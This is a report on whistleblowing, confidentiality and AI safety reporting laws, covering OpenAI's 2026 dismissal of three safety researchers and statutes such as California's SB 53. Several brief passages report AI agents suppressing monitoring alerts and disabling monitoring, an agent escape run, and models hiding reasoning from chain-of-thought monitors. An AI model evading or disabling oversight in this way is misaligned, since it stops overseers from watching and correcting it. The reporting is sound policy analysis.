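This could be enough to change an evaluator's decision. In the earlier example, the evaluator stayed silent because reporting was worth 30 to her and the harm to her would be 60. If the harm to her career is proportional to her manager's suspicion, the expected harm falls to about 21, so she reports.

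This cover makes the list less informative. If nobody has complained, the list will still contain two names on average and at least one about 89% of the time, so a single entry means very little. If five of the ten really complain, the list will contain six names on average, and false entries alone would produce six or more less than 1% of the time. The survey is much better at detecting pressure on half the team than pressure on one person, unless investigators can check each entry against logs.

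False entries also protect an evaluator only if her colleagues could have known the same thing. If she alone saw the result, the manager will ignore the other nine names. The method also suits surveys better than written reports, because software can generate a false "yes" much more easily than a convincing account of a strange log entry. Sharing information more widely helps with both problems. When 200 Anthropic employees have read the same Risk Report, any of them could have written a complaint about what it omits.

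The method has worked in at least one workplace. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh by telephone. When the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, reporting of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5%, and reporting of threatening behaviour rose by 45% from 9.9%. The survey asked about things that could have happened to many workers, so the method is harder to apply to a dangerous capability that only two evaluators have seen.

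### Why more reports can be a good sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data came from NAVEX, the service Anthropic uses. After controlling for other differences between firms, the study found that firms with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

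The two researchers described earlier results in Harvard Business Review in 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of a reporting system, a fairly large rise, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

A company that receives fewer reports may have more problems, because the number of reports also depends on how many problems staff are willing to mention. Suppose employees at one firm report 10% of its 100 problems, while employees at another report half of its 40. The first firm receives 10 reports and has 90 unreported problems, while the second receives 20 reports and has 20 unreported problems. A developer whose board sees no noncompliance reports for a year should therefore ask whether staff know how to file one.

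The study does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Firms with honest managers may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. If so, installing a hotline at a badly run company would change little. All the firms had bought a hotline system from the same supplier, so the study compares heavy with light use and cannot show how firms without a hotline would have fared. The results may not apply to AI developers either. Many employees can recognise harassment or theft, but few can recognise a weak evaluation, and a company could underestimate a model's capabilities for years without being sued.

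Even so, the result suggests that managers act on at least some internal reports. If they ignored them all, heavier use of these systems should not have been associated with less legal trouble, unless better management explains both.

### When company lawyers run the channel

AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. The centre warns that company lawyers must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". Transformer made the same criticism of OpenAI's 2024 policy, under which reports went through the legal team that would also defend the company in a dispute.

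AIWI adds that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people report internally first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had done so, according to its 2021 report. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if reporting externally were just as dangerous.

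A company's interests often match those of an employee who reports a problem. A lawyer who wants to avoid a lawsuit has good reason to fix the problem early, which fits Stubben and Welch's results. Lawyers can also contradict an executive. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer and learned that Altman's account was doubtful.

The interests of the company and the employee who reports a problem diverge when the report creates a liability, or when fixing the problem would cost more than the company expects to pay for ignoring it. An investigation run by lawyers may then protect the company by keeping the findings secret. AIWI notes that OpenAI's 2026 policy does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, over discussions of a report. An employee who later sued for retaliation might be unable to obtain documents supporting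 her case.

OpenAI has since given its Compliance team the central role, but AIWI still considers that team's independence from the legal department and executives unclear. Removing the lawyers would not be enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who need not be a lawyer, would still have an obvious interest in finding that a launch they had approved complied with the policy. Complaints that a launch broke the policy should go to someone who had no part in approving it. Where executives approve every major launch, that usually means a director. OpenAI's staff can take a new complaint to a director but have no stated right to appeal to one.

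AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even internally. An evaluator who follows this advice must first work out what her employment agreement allows her to tell the lawyer about an unreleased model.

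## OpenAI's secrecy agreements and the 2026 dismissals

An evaluator who left OpenAI before May 2024 faced a second agreement. Vox reported that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement's existence secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

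The promise also covered criticism that revealed nothing confidential. A former employee would have broken it by writing that OpenAI tested its models too hastily. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision that let OpenAI cancel vested equity, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, released most of them from the promise, and removed the promise from its exit paperwork.

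In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. OpenAI has since set up a hotline and a policy on raising concerns, but neither gives staff a general right to publish such information.

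A month after the letter, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for providing it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

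That April, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses the account Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that this was normal at the company. OpenAI considered part of the document confidential. He also believed he had angered OpenAI by sending the board a memo about the company's weak protection against theft. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. In 2026 it had much the same dispute with three more researchers.

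### A leak inquiry reaches the safety team

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Before joining, they had helped write a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. People and automated monitors can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less.

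*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a director and a senior executive. Balesni said he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

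On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

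The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking if many innocent people use them. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a given employee is a leaker, and that 95% of leakers set their messages to disappear. Finding such messages raises the chance to about 15% if 60% of innocent colleagues also use them, and to about 51% if 10% do. OpenAI could have estimated the rate among innocent employees from the other phones it inspected, but it has published nothing about those phones.

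### Three dismissals, three explanations

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to The Information and said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI replied the next day, in a statement that Financial Express reproduces, that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

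OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The table compares the reasons they say they heard in person with OpenAI's public comments.

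| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the sole reason |
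| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself |

Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt and that Wang had access to the inbox. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether confidential information reached anyone who should not have had it, and why OpenAI dismissed the three. Associated Press (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

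Outsiders do not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rule they allegedly broke. The Journal describes an inquiry into model designs, but *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

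Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at once. The timing does suggest a single decision, but an inquiry into one leak could also uncover three unrelated violations, which a company might then act on together. OpenAI's secrecy towards the people it dismissed is harder to explain. It said it generally keeps employment matters private, but that only explains why it wouldn't tell the public. Fear of a lawsuit might explain why it refused to tell Korbak which message broke which rule.

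On 29 October, twenty Democratic House members sent Altman 11 sets of questions, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which does not fit the researchers' account very well. Korbak and Balesni say that talking to these outsiders was part of their work, and do not say that they went outside the company to expose wrongdoing.

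### Which disclosures to an assessor are allowed

A disclosure complies with a confidentiality policy only if a permitted person receives permitted information through an approved channel. Greenblatt seems to have been a permitted recipient, since OpenAI had agreed to work with METR and METR had contracted him. If Korbak's Signal messages to him contained only what Korbak could have posted in Slack, Korbak broke at most a rule about channels. That would still be a real breach, because disappearing messages leave no audit trail, and neither Korbak nor OpenAI can now use them to prove what he sent.

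Balesni's case depends more on what the proposal contained. He had permission to discuss it and says he removed the secrets. But when an OpenAI employee proposes that companies not build a certain kind of model, an outsider may guess that OpenAI is considering one. The risk was smaller here because Greenblatt had already written a similar proposal. Balesni also checked with his managers and understood that senior people supported the work. If none of them approved the final text, each side could honestly remember the permission differently.

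Disclosure would be hardest when the design itself is the safety problem. Suppose an assessor asks why a new model's reasoning is harder to monitor, and the reason is a secret technique. An employee could report the effect but not the cause, for example by telling the assessor that monitors catch 60% of planted sabotage attempts in the new model, compared with 85% in the old one.

Anthropic has set a similar limit. Its October agreement gives METR staff access much like an employee's, but excludes "model architectures" from what employees should share because of the high risk of leaks. An assessor can learn a lot from an architecture's effects without knowing the architecture itself. But without that knowledge, METR may be unable to tell whether the next model will be slightly harder to monitor or impossible to monitor. An employee who believes it will be impossible has to make that case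 to her own managers or directors.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI partly did so in November, when it announced agreements with four embedded assessors. One of the four, Apollo Research, may talk to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

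thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An approved employee now has a much better idea of what she may do. A worried employee who is not on the list cannot have a serious conversation with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

### The case for strict confidentiality

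A rival that learns how a leading model works can save months of expensive research, and one careless employee is enough for a thief to get that information. Companies worry about the theft of other secrets too. Apple has accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets, which OpenAI denies.

Secrecy can also protect safety. If a company discovers that a model becomes more capable when it writes down less of its reasoning, every competitor that hears about the technique may be tempted to copy it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" but worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The dismissed researchers shared this worry and gave it as a reason they would not have leaked the story. A safety researcher can therefore want outsiders to know more about a danger and still oppose disclosing a particular design.

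Outside access also depends on trust. Executives who suspect that an assessor's staff are passing on secrets will give the next assessor less access. If employees could decide for themselves which confidential facts an outside group needed, a company could not promise investors or customers confidentiality, and one employee's poor judgment could expose everyone's work. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and that there probably should not be one. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, also opposed an unlimited right to reveal technical secrets, but he argued that whether such damaging dismissals were justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved.

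### Learning the rule from a dismissal

These arguments support strict rules but not unclear ones. Suppose an employee values a permitted conversation with an assessor at 10 and counts losing her job as a loss of 500. If she is certain that the conversation is allowed, she has it. If she thinks there is a 3% chance that the company will later decide it broke a rule and fire her, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the conversation is worth to her, so she stays silent. Vague rules mainly discourage people who are trying to obey them, because someone who plans to sell a model design already knows that this is forbidden.

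Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, and OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees cannot see those grounds. They know that two people who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, and may conclude that they are at greater risk themselves.

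OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while the researchers say staff were developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Both could be right if OpenAI had a firm rule against using Signal but no settled rule on what to tell METR. OpenAI could then have dismissed someone for using Signal without affecting what staff would tell assessors, but only if it had explained the difference to them. OpenAI also promises to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. An employee cannot rely on that promise without knowing why the company decided these three had not acted in good faith.

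OpenAI has made a similar argument against Apple. Entrevue's *OpenAI vs. Apple* describes a 27 November counterclaim in which OpenAI alleges that Apple encourages employees to keep work files on personal iCloud accounts and to use personal messaging accounts. OpenAI says Apple can then threaten to accuse employees who want to leave of stealing trade secrets. If OpenAI is right that tolerating a practice and later punishing it traps employees, the same reasoning applies to its own staff wherever managers had tolerated informal contact with assessors, though it is disputed whether they had.

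A company can solve this problem without weakening secrecy by naming the approved channels, letting staff submit a document for clearance before they share it, and keeping a record of the answer. With such a record, Balesni could have produced a written approval, or OpenAI could have shown that he ignored a refusal. Clearance takes time, which matters in an urgent investigation, so someone would have to be available to answer within hours.

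### Resigning to speak

An employee who can't persuade her managers and may not share the evidence with outsiders can resign and publish her opinion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in September 2026, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In a New York Times interview reprinted in The Irish Times, he said his decision had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" and that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had added to his concerns.

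Little in Coxon's warning was new to his colleagues. One wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying", and another wrote that he "took the group chat public". But it prompted other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to speak up under their own names, and within days the heads of several leading companies had endorsed a slower pace of development. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI thinks researchers had previously kept quiet because they feared seeming alarmist. If so, many of them had stayed silent even though they had no secret to protect, and they spoke up once they could see how many others agreed.

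A resignation shows the public that a well-informed person is worried, but usually doesn't reveal the evidence. The company also loses someone who might have objected to the next launch. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced a group to organise concerned AI workers, urged those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". The public may also wonder about the motives of people who leave with valuable shares. Some readers of another resignation essay that autumn wanted anyone who leaves OpenAI or a rival for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold.

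David Robinson published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, he could have lost his vested equity for publishing such criticism.

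### Robinson's argument about culture

Robinson agreed with others who had left that AI companies were not careful enough, but he thought the cause was more fundamental than particular rules or a lack of laws. OpenAI releases a system, finds problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a culture that "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

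Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, because he did not think existing methods could do this, however carefully staff applied them.

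Culture affects reporting because staff must judge for themselves what counts as a "noteworthy observation", and people in a hurry to launch will count fewer things as noteworthy than people who expect trouble. The September escape supports Robinson on this point, since the run was not stopped in time despite OpenAI's written 30-minute rule. Staff at a well-run airport would probably have practised the procedure before they needed it.

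OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called iterative deployment a "massive success", arguing that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this by deploying them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who helped popularise the approach, now regrets doing so. He still thinks companies should learn from real use, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up launches but teaches little.

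Robinson's evidence comes from one person's experience, and he hired a public relations firm, although Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he said the decision to speak was his alone. Still, he has unusual authority here because he helped write the rules he considers insufficient. California's attorney general has since made a similar charge in a lawsuit filed in November, which alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

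Hiring experts from older industries would not be enough. NASA's engineers followed formal procedures and still came to accept damaged seals. Culture is also harder to check than compliance with a rule. A director can find out whether a report arrived on time, but staff may keep their doubts to themselves even when an executive sincerely praises openness. Robinson thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies. Nuclear plants and airlines already face such incentives, because a regulator can shut a reactor or ground a fleet when managers ignore a warning.

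## Laws that protect or require reporting

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's main AI safety law, requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, tell the state about certain incidents and risks, and let some employees report dangers without punishment. It does not give anyone the power to take a model out of use. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

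*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) reproduces the enacted law, which applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties.

### Which employees may report, and to whom

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator who tests a model's hacking ability clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains a shared package store and notices agents leaving messages in it may not, because her job is to keep the software running.

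The employee may be mistaken but must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

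She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law bars the company from punishing her for this or enforcing a contract that prevents it. For reports that SB 53 protects, a clause requiring the company's consent, like the one whistleblowers alleged at OpenAI, would now be illegal.

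California's older whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, still protects other employees who report legal violations. Covered employees can also report a danger when nobody has broken a law, which matters because a developer can follow all its own rules and still have a dangerous model.

A large developer must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. A good-faith belief is enough to use this channel. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. The law therefore requires some of what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised voluntarily. It also widens a channel as narrow as xAI's, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law.

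If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. While the case continues, the court can grant a temporary order, and an appeal does not suspend that order. In deciding whether to grant one, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from using their rights. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

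These rules on proof would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissals, where the company has explained little in public. In court, the company would have to give its reasons and support them, but only if the researcher had made a protected report. Talking to METR does not count, because the list of recipients does not include private assessors. Warning a senior manager about a dangerous model design might count, if the researcher reasonably believed that the design created a catastrophic risk.

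Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights, but finds the protections inadequate overall. The notices may be more useful than they sound, because many insiders told AIWI that they did not understand their own company's system.

### What the company itself must report

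Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and injury or death caused by the developer losing control of a model or by an intruder gaining access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

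The breach of Hugging Face, the year's best-known AI accident, fits this definition poorly, so the law may not have required a report. Nobody has reported injuries or damage close to $1 billion, and the agents probably did not deceive OpenAI, since critics such as thezvi complained that the company had not looked. A later discovery comes closer to the definition. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

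Incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals for incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Until these totals appear, outsiders cannot tell how often anyone has used the reporting law.

Large developers must also send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This covers the period when staff know far more than outsiders do. But the summary includes only what the company assessed, so an odd result that an evaluator never mentions will be missing from it.

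The broadest duty requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and not to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has complied. If it fails, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies used to make these commitments voluntarily and could quietly break them, but the commitments are now enforceable.

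The company still decides what to promise in its framework, and it may change the framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that commits to a precise test before every launch takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "appropriate evaluation", so lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. A $1 million penalty is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If a week's delay would cost that company $20 million, even the certainty of a fine would not change its decision, though the publicity might.

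### One evaluator and a missing result

Suppose an evaluator at a large California developer gets a new model to take over a test server in 40 of 50 attempts. Under the company's framework, anything above 30 crosses the threshold for hacking. Her team lead reruns the test with weaker tools, gets 12, and includes only the second result in the public launch report.

SB 53 requires that report to summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A summary can leave things out, so the omission is not automatically illegal. But leaving out the one result above the threshold could make the report misleading, and launching without the safeguards that the threshold triggers would breach the framework. She probably has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law.

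An employee can report a concern to their team lead's manager, to a covered colleague with the power to investigate, or directly to the attorney general. An employee who uses the anonymous channel should receive an update within a month, and the directors should learn of the report within three months. Neither deadline helps if the launch is only days away. The law does not require the company to delay the launch while it investigates, or the attorney general to act on the report by any date.

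The enacted text protects employees but not contractors. A July 2025 draft had covered both, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The gap is large in practice because thousands of contractors were on the platforms where Anthropic's biological filters were off, and any of them might have noticed a model answering questions it should have refused.

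If her employer has only $300 million in revenue but has trained a model above the computing threshold, it still cannot legally retaliate against her. But it does not have to provide an anonymous reporting channel, have a framework or publish a summary of its risk results. Leaving out her result would therefore be illegal only if the omission made some other statement about catastrophic risk materially false or misleading. Even then, the company would face no civil penalty under SB 53, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers. She could still base a report on the danger itself.

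SB 53 does not protect an employee who sends the logs to a journalist, even if they are accurate and her managers have ignored her for months. The open letter of June 2024 asked companies to tolerate publication when other routes failed, but California did not require this.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the act copies California's law, including the definition of a critical safety incident. Developers report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

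The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Under New York's rule, a company therefore gains less by delaying a decision about whether an incident occurred. Courts may still have to decide whether a company has learned something when only one on-call engineer knows it.

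New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording may discourage the vaguest promises. Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The RAISE Act bill originally included whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Losing them matters less because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees in every industry, along with former employees and independent contractors, when they report a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contract evaluator may therefore be better protected in New York than in San Francisco.

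Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It has the 72-hour deadline and the same scale of penalties as New York's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of California's protections for covered employees, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates. It omits California's clauses on legal fees, burden of proof and temporary court orders, and it creates no private right to sue over violations. An evaluator dismissed in Illinois would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

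Illinois adds an annual independent audit, from 1 January 2028, of whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day. The developer and the auditor must not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and must describe any material deviations and assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the example, an auditor who compared test logs with the developer's public report could find the missing result even if the evaluator told nobody.

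### Europe's broader protection

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how a company can show that it complies. Meta declined to sign the code.

Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fits the five-day category much better than it fits anything in SB 53. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

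The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered reports of AI Act breaches since the same date. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former workers. They need reasonable grounds for believing their information is true, and they can report directly to an authority. They may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The evaluator who contacted a journalist might therefore be protected in Europe, but not in California. Organisations must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, close to the deadlines Google DeepMind described to the Future of Life Institute.

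The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone who used it in the first eight months had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection, because the EU Whistleblower Directive did not yet cover most breaches of the AI Act. Member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, so it gives little protection to an evaluator who works in San Francisco for an American company.

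### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a security vulnerability involving AI, including a failure to respond to a substantial danger. They could report to their managers, federal regulators or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use arbitration agreements to avoid them.

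The bill would close the contractor gap nationwide, but it would not require incident reports or create binding frameworks. It is still pending and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for serious incidents | Staff protected | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Covered employees | $1 million per violation |
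| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None under the Act; general state law applies | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Covered employees, with fewer remedies | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days | Employees, contractors, former staff | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
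| Federal bill | Pending | None | Employees and contractors, current and former | Damages to the employee |

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law in its handling of safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company called the wording of its safety framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Its reading depended on the model being unable to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had concluded this from its tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such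 autonomy.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He has a point, because a company that writes its own rule can easily fix an unclear sentence. If companies could decide what their frameworks mean in the document that announces a launch, the duty to comply would restrain them very little.

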